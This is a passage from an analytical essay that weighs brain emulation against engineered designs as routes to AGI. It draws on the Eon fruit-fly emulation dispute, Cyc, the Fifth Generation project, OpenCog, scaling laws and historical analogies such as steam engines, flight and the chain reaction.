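In 2024, a group at Berkeley produced the fly model behind most of the excitement. They used the same simple equations for every neuron in the female map and ignored cell shape and much of the chemistry. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that responded and their approximate firing rates matched recordings from real flies. They also used the model to identify pathways involved in feeding and grooming. So the wiring alone carries a good deal of information about what a brain does. But the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere, and the model didn't learn, fly or court.

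Existing brain models generally lack learning. Schons argues that an emulation needs a wiring map, some cells other than neurons, chemical signals such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and connections that change with experience. No existing model has all of these.

### The uploaded fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up that wants to emulate human brains, released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed and fed while simulated neurons flickered beside it. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The Decoder reported the claim in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

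*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* gives the most detailed criticism of the demonstration. Eon joined the Berkeley model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. An event in the virtual world, such as touching sugar, activated sensory neurons in the brain model, which then ran for 15 milliseconds. Eon read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons and translated it into a command like "walk forward" or "groom". Controllers in the body model, which could already produce walking and grooming, turned the command into movement. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this, and Eon simulated none of them. A short script that made the simulated fly groom when dusty, feed when it met sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video.

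Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the fly a work in progress, and the company conceded that the visual activity in the video was "somewhat decorative". The dispute was over the word "uploaded". Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, as saying he had told the company not to use the word without very good evidence.

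Neuroscientists at the University of Washington responded with a joke experiment. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, to the body of a fly, and trained a network in between by trial and error until the fly walked. If a worm's brain can appear to make a fly walk, then walking is poor evidence that anyone has emulated a fly's brain. The paper's reviewers mostly agreed, but fairly noted that crawling and walking are both rhythmic, so the worm circuit might have contributed to the walking. The team could have tested this by substituting shuffled or random wiring, but had not done so.

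The new male map fills the gap at the nerve cord, but public demonstrations have not become much more convincing. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined a wave of demonstrations that followed the map's release. In one, a virtual fly plays a rhythm game. Its maker said that it was overtrained on a single track and failed on others. The demonstration also made little use of what the fly saw.

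### Prices and dates

A mouse is the next big test, and the estimated cost of mapping its brain's wiring has fallen very fast. Schons reports that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million and human correction $7–21 billion, and that the whole job would take up to 17 years. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit developing an alternative method, attributed more than 95 percent of the cost to correction. Google has since released a tracing program that, by Schons's account, cuts this labour about 80-fold. That would reduce Wellcome's estimate for correction to about $90–260 million.

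Schons now expects the first mouse map to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, or perhaps $100 million over five years. IFP, a think tank, suggests nearer $30 million. These are all projections for methods that nobody has used on a whole mouse brain. The American programme BRAIN CONNECTS aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. NINDS, a US government health institute, expected the programme to receive $150 million over five years.

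Schons estimates the time and cost of emulating a brain separately from those of mapping its wiring. He thinks an accurate model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval fish's, could come within three to eight years. If it does, he guesses that a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic and allows another ten years for the mouse and another 20 to 50 for the human. His human budget looks low, since he also extrapolates a cost of about $100 billion for the first human wiring map alone. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, far sooner than Schons estimates.

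Premise 2 has therefore held up well. The science did take decades. By the mid-2020s, Kurzweil's date, it had reached only a fly brain, and Goertzel's guess of 2040 now looks a little early. If emulation takes until 2048, D in the arrival model rises from 33 years to 41, and the minimum chance of success at which a lone team should try a 13-year design drops from 0.39 to 0.32. Adding Schons's 20 to 50 years lowers it to between 0.21 and 0.14.

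Some of that delay comes from lack of effort, though. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Goertzel complained that nobody had seriously funded AGI, and brain emulation researchers could have made a similar complaint for most of this period. More money might bring the date forward. Better AI has already done so by doing the tracing, but Schons doubts that it can speed up everything else as much, because tissue takes time to fix, expand and scan whatever software the laboratory uses.

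### The forecast that puts emulation first

Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote a book about a society of emulated minds, took nearly the opposite view to Goertzel's. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), he expected computers to match the brain within about a century if researchers manage to emulate one, and otherwise in two to four centuries. On those estimates, the supposedly slow route of emulation would take at most half as long as an engineered design, so a lone team trying to minimise its expected wait should start with emulation even if the design were certain to work.

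A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* compares brain emulation to stealing a technology instead of designing it. If an advanced civilisation had locked its nanotechnology in a nearby vault, people who steadily got better at picking locks could suddenly own machines they had no idea how to invent. Similarly, evolution has already designed a mind, and researchers would only need to copy it. If designing minds is extremely hard, copying one could easily be quicker, even with decades of microscopy work still to do.

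Hanson's forecast of a century for emulation is still compatible with Schons's range. But Hanson's forecast of two to four centuries for all other routes looks much too long after the progress of language models since 2017, and his ranking of the routes depended on it.

AI experts disagreed about emulation, but their views didn't match their professional interests. Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let them choose more than one. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the groups gave very similar answers except about whole brain emulation. None of the respondents from the 100 most cited AI authors chose it, compared with 46 percent of those from conferences on artificial general intelligence. Goertzel chaired that conference series, so many of those who chose emulation probably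 knew the engineered designs well.

The survey can't show whether emulation is certain to work, because respondents answered a different question. A respondent who was certain that copying a brain would succeed in 2150, long after engineers had built artificial general intelligence another way, could reasonably have left emulation out of their answer.

### Is a copy still sure to work?

Nothing that researchers have found since 2007 suggests that the brain does anything a machine could not reproduce. Premise 1 still holds in that form, but it means only that a sufficiently detailed copy would work, and nobody knows how much detail is enough. Besides neurons and their connections, Zanichelli and colleagues list glial cells (the brain's other main type of cell), hormones, the rules by which connections change, and possibly the diffusion of individual signalling molecules. They call the choice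 between these a strictly empirical question. The physicist Richard Jones has argued that an emulation would have to reproduce the brain at the level of molecules, and that this makes the project infeasible.

The worm is the usual evidence for pessimism. Researchers have had its wiring since 1986, as Zimmer (2025) recounts, but still have not fully emulated it, even though it has only 302 neurons. Schons attributes this to inadequate recordings. A crawling worm bends and swings its head too much for current software to follow, so the best recordings capture less than a third of its neurons while it moves freely. This is a good but partial explanation. Nobody can yet tell whether the worm is hard to emulate because data are missing or because the models leave out something that matters, so a complete recording may not be enough.

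Adding detail indiscriminately is also risky. One reviewer of *The digital sphinx* called Blue Brain a failed mega-project and concluded from it that more biological detail doesn't by itself produce a working model or a better understanding. Researchers would also have to measure each extra kind of detail in every neuron. Schons says an accurate model might need hundreds of different molecular labels, which would undermine his estimates.

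Emulation does have an advantage here that Novamente lacked, because its builders can practise on small brains. They can silence the same neuron in a living fly and in the model, and see whether both change in the same way. If they don't, the builders learn that something is missing long before anyone pays to emulate a human brain. The field currently has no agreed test of this sort, and Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded to Eon's claim by asking for one. Another reviewer of the sphinx paper asked how its authors would have discovered that their model was meaningless if they hadn't built it to be meaningless.

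So the earlier assumption that an emulation project has an 80 percent chance of being viable is not obviously too low. Schons makes his dates for mice and humans conditional on first succeeding with a small brain. If a team gets complete wiring maps, good recordings and molecular labels from the same few flies or fish, and its model still fails in new situations, lack of data will no longer be a good explanation.

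## How engineered designs for general intelligence have fared

Goertzel's fourth premise was that an engineered design may fail. Builders of such designs have had longer to show results than researchers working on brain emulation, who had to wait for better microscopes. Japan's Fifth Generation project, Cyc, and the work that began with Novamente each ran for ten years or more. A design can fall short because money runs out or computers are too slow, but it is a dead end only if the idea is wrong.

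### The Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set up the institute ICOT to develop a new kind of computer. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* proposed logical inference over stores of knowledge as the core of future computing. ICOT chose logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules, such as the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, and the machine answers questions by searching for a proof. According to a project summary reproduced in Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993), ICOT planned to build a prototype within ten years that had a thousand processors and made between 100 million and a billion inferences per second. ICOT did not promise AGI, and its stated goal of "knowledge information processing" was too vague to establish exactly what the machines would have to do.

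The Fifth Generation project's problems did not come from a lack of money. The ministry paid about 54 billion yen over eleven years, one year longer than planned. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts this at $417 million and reports that around 100 young engineers took part. They built five models of parallel machine, including one with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum.

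Ehud Shapiro, whose programming language had influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project, came to Tokyo to evaluate it. Shapiro (1992) judged that ICOT had reached its technical goals. Its applications showed that logic programming was practical but not, as he and others had hoped, that it was better than the alternatives. A New York Times article that month, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, was harsher. It reported that the project had missed many of its goals and that Japan's computer industry didn't want the technology. The project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, complained that critics had first called the project too reckless and now blamed it for falling short.

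Part of the trouble was the idea itself. ICOT had started with Prolog, a language that backtracks when a line of proof fails, returning to the last choice and trying another. Backtracking is hard to coordinate across many processors. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) explains that ICOT therefore moved to a language that commits to the first rule whose precondition holds. The new language suited parallel machines, but it gave up the automatic search through alternatives that had made Prolog attractive for reasoning.

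ICOT's hardware was fast enough but unpopular. Its software ran only on its own machines, and *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) reports that Japanese companies refused to turn those machines into products. According to the same paper, the project was right to emphasise parallel computing. Developers now train neural networks on thousands of processors at once, which supports that judgement, but ICOT was wrong about what people would want to run on parallel machines.

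### Cyc

Fearing the Japanese project, American computer companies formed a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and in 1984 Douglas Lenat left Stanford to start Cyc there. Lenat had already written programs that found mathematical concepts and winning tactics for a war game, but they always stopped producing new ideas. He concluded that they lacked common sense.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, complained that large programs took too much labour to write and broke down on problems their builders hadn't foreseen. They proposed writing common sense down by hand, once and for all, in a logical language. Lenat (1995) gives as examples that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter but half a table isn't a table. Once it had enough of this knowledge, Cyc was supposed to read ordinary text and learn the rest for itself.

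The 1985 plan estimated that the first two stages would take about 150 person-years. In the early 1990s Lenat expected that Cyc would learn more easily by reading than from its staff once it had about 10 million facts, in 1994 or 1995. By 1995 it had about a million. After eighteen years, the project had taken $60 million and 600 person-years, according to Stanford Magazine. In 2016 Lenat declared Cyc ready for commercial work (MIT Technology Review, *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, 2016). *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) reports no breakthrough and quotes a final tally of $200 million, 2,000 person-years and 30 million assertions, three times as many as Lenat had once thought sufficient.

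Funding is hard to blame, because Cyc kept going for almost forty years, which hardly any other project of this kind has managed. It did so although it had to find its own money after leaving the consortium in 1994, and MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* dates the project's first substantial government contract to 1996. The slowest part was people writing rules, so slow computers were not the main obstacle either.

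Cyc suits the arrival model better than Novamente does because it received years of serious work. If a viable design of this kind takes ten years on average to succeed, which is roughly what Lenat planned for, then forty years without success reduce the odds that it is viable by a factor of about 55. If it takes forty years on average, the odds fall by a factor of only 2.7. Lenat's targets kept moving towards the longer figure. By 2001 he was hoping that Cyc would reach 100 million assertions by 2007, and only then know as much as a typical person.

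Marcus, in *Doug Lenat 1950 2023*, defends Cyc by arguing that somebody still has to get machines to represent and reason about common sense. That argument supports Cyc's goal and would hold even if its method were a dead end. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called Cyc a magnificent experiment, mainly for showing that logic alone was not enough.

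### Novamente, OpenCog and Hyperon

Novamente never had that much funding. In 2008 its makers released code from the system as OpenCog, an open-source project whose cooperating algorithms shared one store of knowledge.

Goertzel is fairly frank about OpenCog's progress in posts on his own website, which run up to *AI for Theorem-Proving 2019* (2019). In 2018 he described it as "still mostly in R&D phase". Its best-known use was in Sophia, a humanoid robot, but most of Sophia's public appearances used a prepared script or a chatbot. OpenCog could not control the robot stably in real time until 2018, after several years of effort. In 2016 another robot had used OpenCog to work through a few syllogisms, with logic that Goertzel called trivial.

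In December 2017 SingularityNET, Goertzel's planned marketplace for AI services, raised $36 million by selling digital tokens, and he wrote that he finally had significant funding for his AGI visions. The money also had to pay for building the marketplace, so OpenCog can't have received all of it.

His team then rebuilt OpenCog from the ground up as Hyperon. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) explains that the original dates from a time when computers and data were too scarce for rapid experiments, so researchers advanced mostly by thinking about what intelligence is. A paper by Goertzel (2025), in *OpenCog Hyperon*, presents the new system as a practical path to AGI. A promotional article on MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, claimed pilot uses in games, biology and robotics by 2025, but such pilots needn't test the central idea.

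Goertzel's predicted dates have also slipped. He once thought human-level AGI quite possible by 2020, but in *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015) he expected it in one to two decades, or between 2025 and 2035. In January 2026, in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* (Goertzel, 2026), he thought a breakthrough that year possible but not probable.

Lack of money and computing power is a good excuse for Novamente but a weaker one for the work that followed. The team has still not shown that combining its algorithms avoids the exponential growth that would defeat each one alone. The idea is more untested than refuted, and because each rewrite starts the effort over, there is no obvious date on which a sceptic could say it has failed.

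### How neural networks took the lead

In October 2007, the month of Nason's interview with Goertzel, researchers at IBM and Vassar College listed 19 approaches to AI in *Four Paths to AI* (Connell and Livingston, 2007). Neural networks were a single entry. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the network's errors. Researchers had used backpropagation, the standard training method, since the 1980s, but many in the field preferred other methods that were easier to analyse and often did as well on small datasets.

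That changed with an image-recognition contest in 2012. Each program had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph, choosing from a thousand categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network that missed 15.3 percent of the time, against 26.2 percent for the best rival. They had trained it for less than a week on two gaming graphics cards. The network's general plan dated from the 1980s, but researchers had lacked fast, cheap parallel hardware and a collection of over a million photographs labelled by people.

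Language took longer. Networks for text usually processed one word at a time, and each step had to wait for the one before, so extra processors helped only so much. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google described the transformer, which processes all the words in a passage at once and learns how much each should influence the others. They built it for translation, but it mattered for AGI mainly because it let developers train much larger networks in a reasonable time.

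OpenAI used the design for GPT-3, which Tom Brown and colleagues described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable weights, and OpenAI trained it to predict the next word fragment in text totalling about 300 billion fragments. Given a few examples in its input, it could often translate, answer questions or do small sums without separate training for those tasks.

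Language models learned a good deal of common sense from text, although critics such as Marcus found gaps. This weakened the case for Cyc. Lenat had thought that a machine couldn't pick up common sense from books, because authors don't write down what everybody knows.

### What a scaling law predicts

Also in 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured a model's loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the word that actually comes next. With the best use of computation C, the loss followed

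L ∝ C^(−0.05).

Ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11 percent, and a thousand times cuts it by about 29 percent. These gains were small but regular over many orders of magnitude, so a developer could train a few small models, draw the curve and estimate the loss of a model trained with far more computation.

A scaling law is a fit to one training recipe, and a better recipe can change it. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. They fitted

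L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of text, and the other letters are constants estimated from experiments. E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can always guess the next word. A model they built on this principle, with 70 billion weights, beat one with 280 billion that had used about the same computation.

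The curve does not show which abilities will appear. In Brown and colleagues' tests, a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion weights got about half of two-digit additions right and fewer than one in ten three-digit additions. The full model got all of the two-digit additions right and 80 percent of the three-digit ones. By Kaplan's formula for model size, the increase in weights should reduce the loss by a little under a fifth, but that figure gives no indication that three-digit addition will improve so sharply.

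Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many such jumps come from how answers are scored. If an answer needs ten correct symbols in a row, and a model's accuracy on each symbol rises steadily from 50 to 90 percent, its chance of getting the whole answer right goes from 0.1 percent to 35 percent. This makes the jumps less mysterious, but to forecast an ability, a developer still has to know which smaller skills it depends on and measure those.

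Connell and Livingston anticipated this problem in 2007. One of their four groups believed that AI had the essentials in place and just needed more of something. Connell and Livingston asked whether people in this group could tell from early gains if progress would level off. Scaling laws made this possible for prediction error. Cyc belonged to the same group because it needed more facts. Lenat could count its assertions, but he had no comparable curve to predict how much another million would help.

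### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, argued that AI researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. He wrote that this helps at first but later limits progress, and that such programs lose to ones based on search and learning, general methods that improve as computation gets cheaper. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

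Cyc fits this almost perfectly. The Fifth Generation fits less well, because the project relied heavily on computation and its machines drew inferences very quickly. But they mostly worked with rules that people had written, and extra computation doesn't help much if a program can't use it to learn.

The best-known reply came within days from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that people still supplied ingenuity, but at different points in the work. The designers of image-recognition networks built in the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture, and other people had to collect and label the photographs. He also objected that computation costs money and uses energy, and that its price was no longer falling as fast as before.

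Brooks seems right about the history, and the transformer supports his view, since people had to invent it. But Sutton accepted building in a way of learning, which is very different from building in a million facts about everyday things. The dispute is about how much structure to build in, and it doesn't rule out a design like Goertzel's, in which some parts learn and people decide how the parts fit together. Sutton's lesson also gives no timescale, and a team that followed it in 1990 would have waited more than twenty years to succeed.

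### Goertzel's side or Kurzweil's?

Neural networks take their name and first ideas from the brain, so Kurzweil could count them on his side. Connell and Livingston classified them as emulation, along with Markram's Blue Brain. But they also put programs that follow the stages of child development in that category, which would place part of Novamente on Kurzweil's side too. Resemblance to the brain is therefore a poor way to decide which designs count for his side.

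Goertzel and Kurzweil disagreed about whether engineers had to wait for new neuroscience, and the history of neural networks supports Goertzel's view that they didn't. The simplified neuron dates from 1943, and the layout of image-recognition networks was partly inspired by studies of cats' vision from around 1960. Kurzweil was counting on brain scans of rapidly increasing resolution, but neither the transformer nor GPT-3 depended on them. He can fairly say, however, that he expected methods inspired by the brain to do well.

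Goertzel made two bets, with different results: that engineering would advance faster than neuroscience, and that Novamente would work. Engineering has advanced faster so far, though no engineered system has settled the argument about AGI. The arrival model used a single probability p for both bets, which is right for a team with one design but not for the whole field. If each of the 19 approaches in the 2007 catalogue had an independent 5 percent chance of being viable, the chance that at least one was viable would be 62 percent. Somebody could then have been fairly confident in engineering as a route while expecting each project, including his own, to fail.

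### How often do designs fail?

None of the three programmes produced general intelligence, but three failures are weak evidence of how often such designs succeed. Even if 63 percent succeeded, three failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty. A larger sample seems to help. In *40 years of cognitive architectures*, Iuliia Kotseruba and John Tsotsos reviewed 84 cognitive architectures, which are designs for the overall organisation of a mind. If all 84 were fair attempts at AGI and all had failed, a success rate above about 3.5 percent would be hard to believe.

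It would be unfair to count each of these architectures as a full failure. Many were meant to model human psychology or control a robot, many came from small teams with little money, and 49 of the 84 were still under development at the time of the review.

The failures aren't independent. The Fifth Generation and Cyc both relied on logic and hand-written rules, so if that was the mistake, they are closer to one failure than to two. The failure rate also depends on what counts as a single design. Neural networks can count as one approach that worked or as hundreds of networks, most of which failed.

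The hardest problem is deciding when a design has failed. In 2000 a reviewer could have classed neural networks as a failed design, alongside Cyc. They had been through several waves of enthusiasm since the 1950s and were out of favour again. Their supporters were asking for more data and faster computers, but supporters of a design that could never work would ask for the same things, so a reviewer who always accepted that explanation would never have judged any design a failure.

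By then, neural networks did useful work on small problems, such as reading handwritten digits on cheques, and researchers could measure whether more data improved them. Cyc had useful applications too, but its supporters had no similar measurements to show that it was getting closer to learning for itself. A low p, perhaps between 5 and 20 percent, seems reasonable for a new design without such measurements, although this is a judgement from a handful of cases, not an estimated rate.

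## Whether engineering can go ahead of the science

Goertzel's third premise was that engineers need not wait for the science that brain emulation requires. Language models support him on this narrow point, since their builders made a lot of progress without new brain scans. But engineers might still need a theory of intelligence, from brain science or elsewhere, before any design could work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, made this argument, the strongest against the premise, in November 2007, a month after Nason's interview with Goertzel.

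### The people who could not explain addition

In Yudkowsky's *Artificial Addition* (2007), people can add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Their pocket calculators are lookup tables in which experts have entered the answers for numbers up to one hundred, so two hundred plus two hundred returns an error. Nobody has built a general adding machine, and the best experts expect it to take at least a century.

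In this imagined world, each plan for building a machine that does arithmetic is a real proposal for AI with "arithmetic" substituted for "intelligence". Some people want to store more sums, or let a machine read them on the web. Others want the machine to learn from groups of apples, as children do, or want to evolve one. Some would wait for a computer as powerful as the brain, or scan a brain neuron by neuron. One person proposes a neural network, which could do arithmetic without its makers understanding how. The plans include versions of Cyc and brain emulation, so Yudkowsky was not taking Kurzweil's side against Goertzel.

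The plans look silly because the reader knows a general method for addition, which is to write the numbers in digits, add them column by column, and carry. This method takes a table of 100 single-digit sums and one rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. A lookup table for every pair of numbers from zero to one hundred has 10,201 entries, and one for every pair up to a million has about a trillion.

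Yudkowsky argues that people who lack such an insight usually don't know they need it. Each shortcut therefore looks promising to them, and when they say they can't see why it wouldn't work, this shows only that they don't know the obstacles. He adds that working designs are a tiny fraction of possible designs, so a guess will almost certainly fail. He concludes, "Until you know your idea will work, it won't," and compares the builders to people shooting blindfolded at a distant target.

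He softened this position a year later. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), he granted that duplicating a brain or rerunning evolution would eventually work without understanding, although rerunning evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. Ignorance would therefore make the task harder but not impossible. He still thought that builders should be able to explain step by step how a design would produce intelligence, without pointing to humans as an example, which medieval alchemists couldn't do for their attempts to make gold.

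The comparison with arithmetic works only if intelligence also rests on a compact insight. A commenter whom Yudkowsky addressed as Robin, presumably Robin Hanson, replied that some systems are just a mass of details, and asked how often powerful insights come along and how many AI would need. Yudkowsky answered that people should first ask whether compact insights exist, and only then whether anyone is likely to find them in a reasonable time. That order is fair, but a team deciding whether to wait needs both answers, because a theory that takes two hundred years to find would not help it.

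### Networks that learned to add

The joke about neural networks has aged badly, because a neural network has since done some arithmetic. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 could do two-digit sums and most three-digit ones, though nobody had programmed in a rule for carrying. A defender of Yudkowsky could point out that it got only about a quarter of four-digit sums right, and about a tenth of five-digit ones. That looks rather like a calculator that looks up stored answers and fails on sums outside its table.

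A smaller experiment is harder to explain away. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours, showing it 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first the network memorised those pairs and failed on the rest, but after much more training it got the unseen pairs right too. When the researchers analysed the network, they found it had converted the numbers into angles around a circle and combined them using trigonometric identities. Nobody had given it this method, and the researchers discovered it by studying a network that could already do the task.

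So an idea can work even if its builders don't know beforehand that it will. In 2012, a reader commenting on *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a repost of Yudkowsky's second essay, had already objected that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that work but that people don't understand. Yudkowsky seems to have changed his view since then. In a 2023 TED talk he said that nobody understood how modern AI systems do what they do, and guessed that something smarter than humanity might be no more than two large breakthroughs away. He meant this as a warning. Whether people can control a machine they don't understand is a separate problem.

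His defenders can reply that he was attacking a bad reason for trusting neural networks, their resemblance to the brain, and never claimed that they would fail. He did attack that reason, but "it won't" is a prediction, so this reading is too generous to him. A better reply is that the builders had a working science of learning, though not of what the network learns. They knew why backpropagation reduces errors, and they had to invent network structures that could learn efficiently. Defenders can also say that the lack of understanding made training inefficient, because GPT-3 needed thousands of times as much language as a child hears while growing up.

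Training is more efficient than blind search because failed attempts help show what to change. Suppose a design requires 20 yes-or-no choices, all of which must be right. If each trial shows only success or failure, the builder has about a million combinations to search and will need about 500,000 trials on average. If each trial also shows whether changing one choice made the design better, about 20 trials are enough. Backpropagation gives this second kind of feedback for every weight in a network at once.

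The shortcut depends on being able to judge the choices separately. Goertzel's algorithms were supposed to work only in combination, so his team could have got most of the design right and seen little evidence of it.

### Engines, wings and balloons

Engineers in other fields have often gone ahead of the theory. Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger, had a steam engine pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the atmosphere pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. Thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, began 112 years later with a book by Sadi Carnot, who was trying to explain engines that already existed. In modern terms, he found that an engine can turn at most

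1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

of its heat into work, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100 °C and cooling water at 20 °C, the limit is about 21 percent. Newcomen's engines managed 1 percent or less, so engineers had plenty of room for improvement without knowing where the limit was.

Steam engineers found improvements by measuring how much water an engine raised for each bushel of coal. Around 1770 John Smeaton built a small trial engine, changed one thing at a time, and nearly doubled the figure. James Watt noticed that Newcomen's engine wasted most of its steam reheating a cylinder it had just cooled, so he condensed the steam in a separate vessel. From 1811 a monthly report compared Cornwall's pumping engines, which let engineers see whose changes had worked.

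Newcomen's steam engine came before thermodynamics, but it did rest on some earlier physics. Experimenters had shown in the 1640s and 1650s that the atmosphere presses on everything and will push hard into a vacuum. Without that idea, there is little reason to cool a cylinder full of steam.

Flight is a closer call. Yudkowsky has used it on his own side, since somebody who knows only that birds fly needs a concept of lift before he can build anything. The Wright brothers had the concept, and a formula:

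L = k × S × V² × C.

Here L is the lift, S is the wing's area, V is the airspeed, C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant for the pressure of moving air. But their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift the published figures predicted. The accepted value of k, which came from Smeaton, was about 50 percent too high.

That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel from a wooden box and a fan, and tested about 200 model wings in it to measure C for themselves. Their 1902 glider flew much as they had calculated. They made hundreds of glides in it, and added an engine the next year. The Wrights worked without the modern theory of lift, which explains lift by the circulation of air around the wing and took shape in Germany and Russia between 1902 and 1906.

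The Wright brothers' example supports Goertzel less than it seems to. They did a fair amount of the science themselves instead of waiting for it, and measurements count as prerequisite science just as theories do. Their measurements took a few weeks. Samuel Langley, who had $50,000 from the US War Department, went from unmanned models to a full-size aircraft with a man on board. It fell into the Potomac twice, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew.

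A builder can even succeed with a false theory. The Montgolfier brothers, who launched hot-air balloons in 1783, thought smoke lifted the balloons. This mistake didn't stop them, because they could test their idea by lighting a fire under a bag and seeing whether it rose.

### Why the chain reaction was different

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A neutron would break up an atom, the atom would release more neutrons, and those would break up more atoms. He didn't know which element would do this, and spent years looking at the wrong ones. Late in 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found to their surprise that neutrons turned some of their uranium into barium. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. The theory of fission came after its discovery but before the first reactor.

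Physicists needed to know R, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. If R is below 1, each neutron fed in leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) neutrons in total before the chain reaction dies out. In 1941 Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University stacked graphite and uranium oxide, measured how the neutrons thinned out with distance, and calculated an R of 0.87. At that value each neutron leads to fewer than eight in total, far too few to produce noticeable heat.

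The figure of 0.87 was for an infinitely large pile, so adding more of the same materials could not have raised R to 1. The group knew this from Fermi's calculation before buying more, and looked for purer materials and a better arrangement. In Chicago in December 1942 it got R just above 1, with about 360 tonnes of graphite and more than 40 tonnes of uranium and its oxides. Somebody with the same materials but no theory would have seen no difference between piles at 0.5, 0.87 and 0.99, and would have had no reason to order more graphite.

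Even here, people needed theory only to produce a chain reaction quickly. A uranium deposit in Gabon sustained a chain reaction about two billion years ago, when natural uranium contained more of the isotope that splits easily. Evolution likewise produced brains without a theory of intelligence, but it took a very long time.

### When trials can stand in for theory

Engineers could get ahead of the theory when trials were cheap, results came quickly and partial success was visible. The table applies these three conditions to the historical cases and to two of the engineered routes to AGI.

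| Case | One trial | Time to a result | Sign of partial success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | A changed part, or a small trial engine | Hours or days | More water raised per bushel of coal |
| The Wrights' wings | A model wing in a wind tunnel | Minutes | More lift for the same drag |
| Chain reaction | Tons of very pure graphite and uranium | Weeks, including the stacking | None without neutron counts and a theory to interpret them |
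| Trained network | A small training run | Hours or days | Lower prediction error |
| Hand-built architecture such as Novamente | Years of programming | Years | Unclear, since success at fetch is weak evidence about hard problems |

Visible partial success probably matters most. Fermi's trials were slow and expensive, but he needed only a few dozen because he could use theory to get a number from each failure. Novamente's trials were also expensive, but they gave no such number. Premise 3 is therefore much safer to assume for trained networks than for the design Goertzel had in mind when he relied on it.

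We still have no equivalent of R for trained networks. Their prediction error falls as they grow, but that doesn't show that they will reach general intelligence. A nuclear pile that was going to level off at 0.87, short of the 1 needed for a self-sustaining chain reaction, would also have improved as it grew.

### Drugs found without a target

A few inventions picked in hindsight can support nearly any conclusion. Drug discovery allows a more systematic comparison, because companies have used both approaches for decades. In a target-based search, chemists pick a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that they believe plays a part in a disease, and look for a drug that acts on it. In phenotypic screening, they test many compounds on cells or animals and keep those that have the desired effect, even if nobody knows how they work.

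In a 2011 study, David Swinney and Jason Anthony reviewed the 259 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 1999 and 2008. They counted 75 as first in class, meaning that they worked by a new mechanism. Of these, 50 were small molecules, which chemists can synthesise, and 25 were biologics, such as antibodies. Phenotypic screening produced 28 of the 50 small molecules and target-based work produced 17, although the industry was concentrating on targets at the time. Among the 164 follower drugs, which use known mechanisms, target-based work produced 83 and phenotypic screening produced 30.

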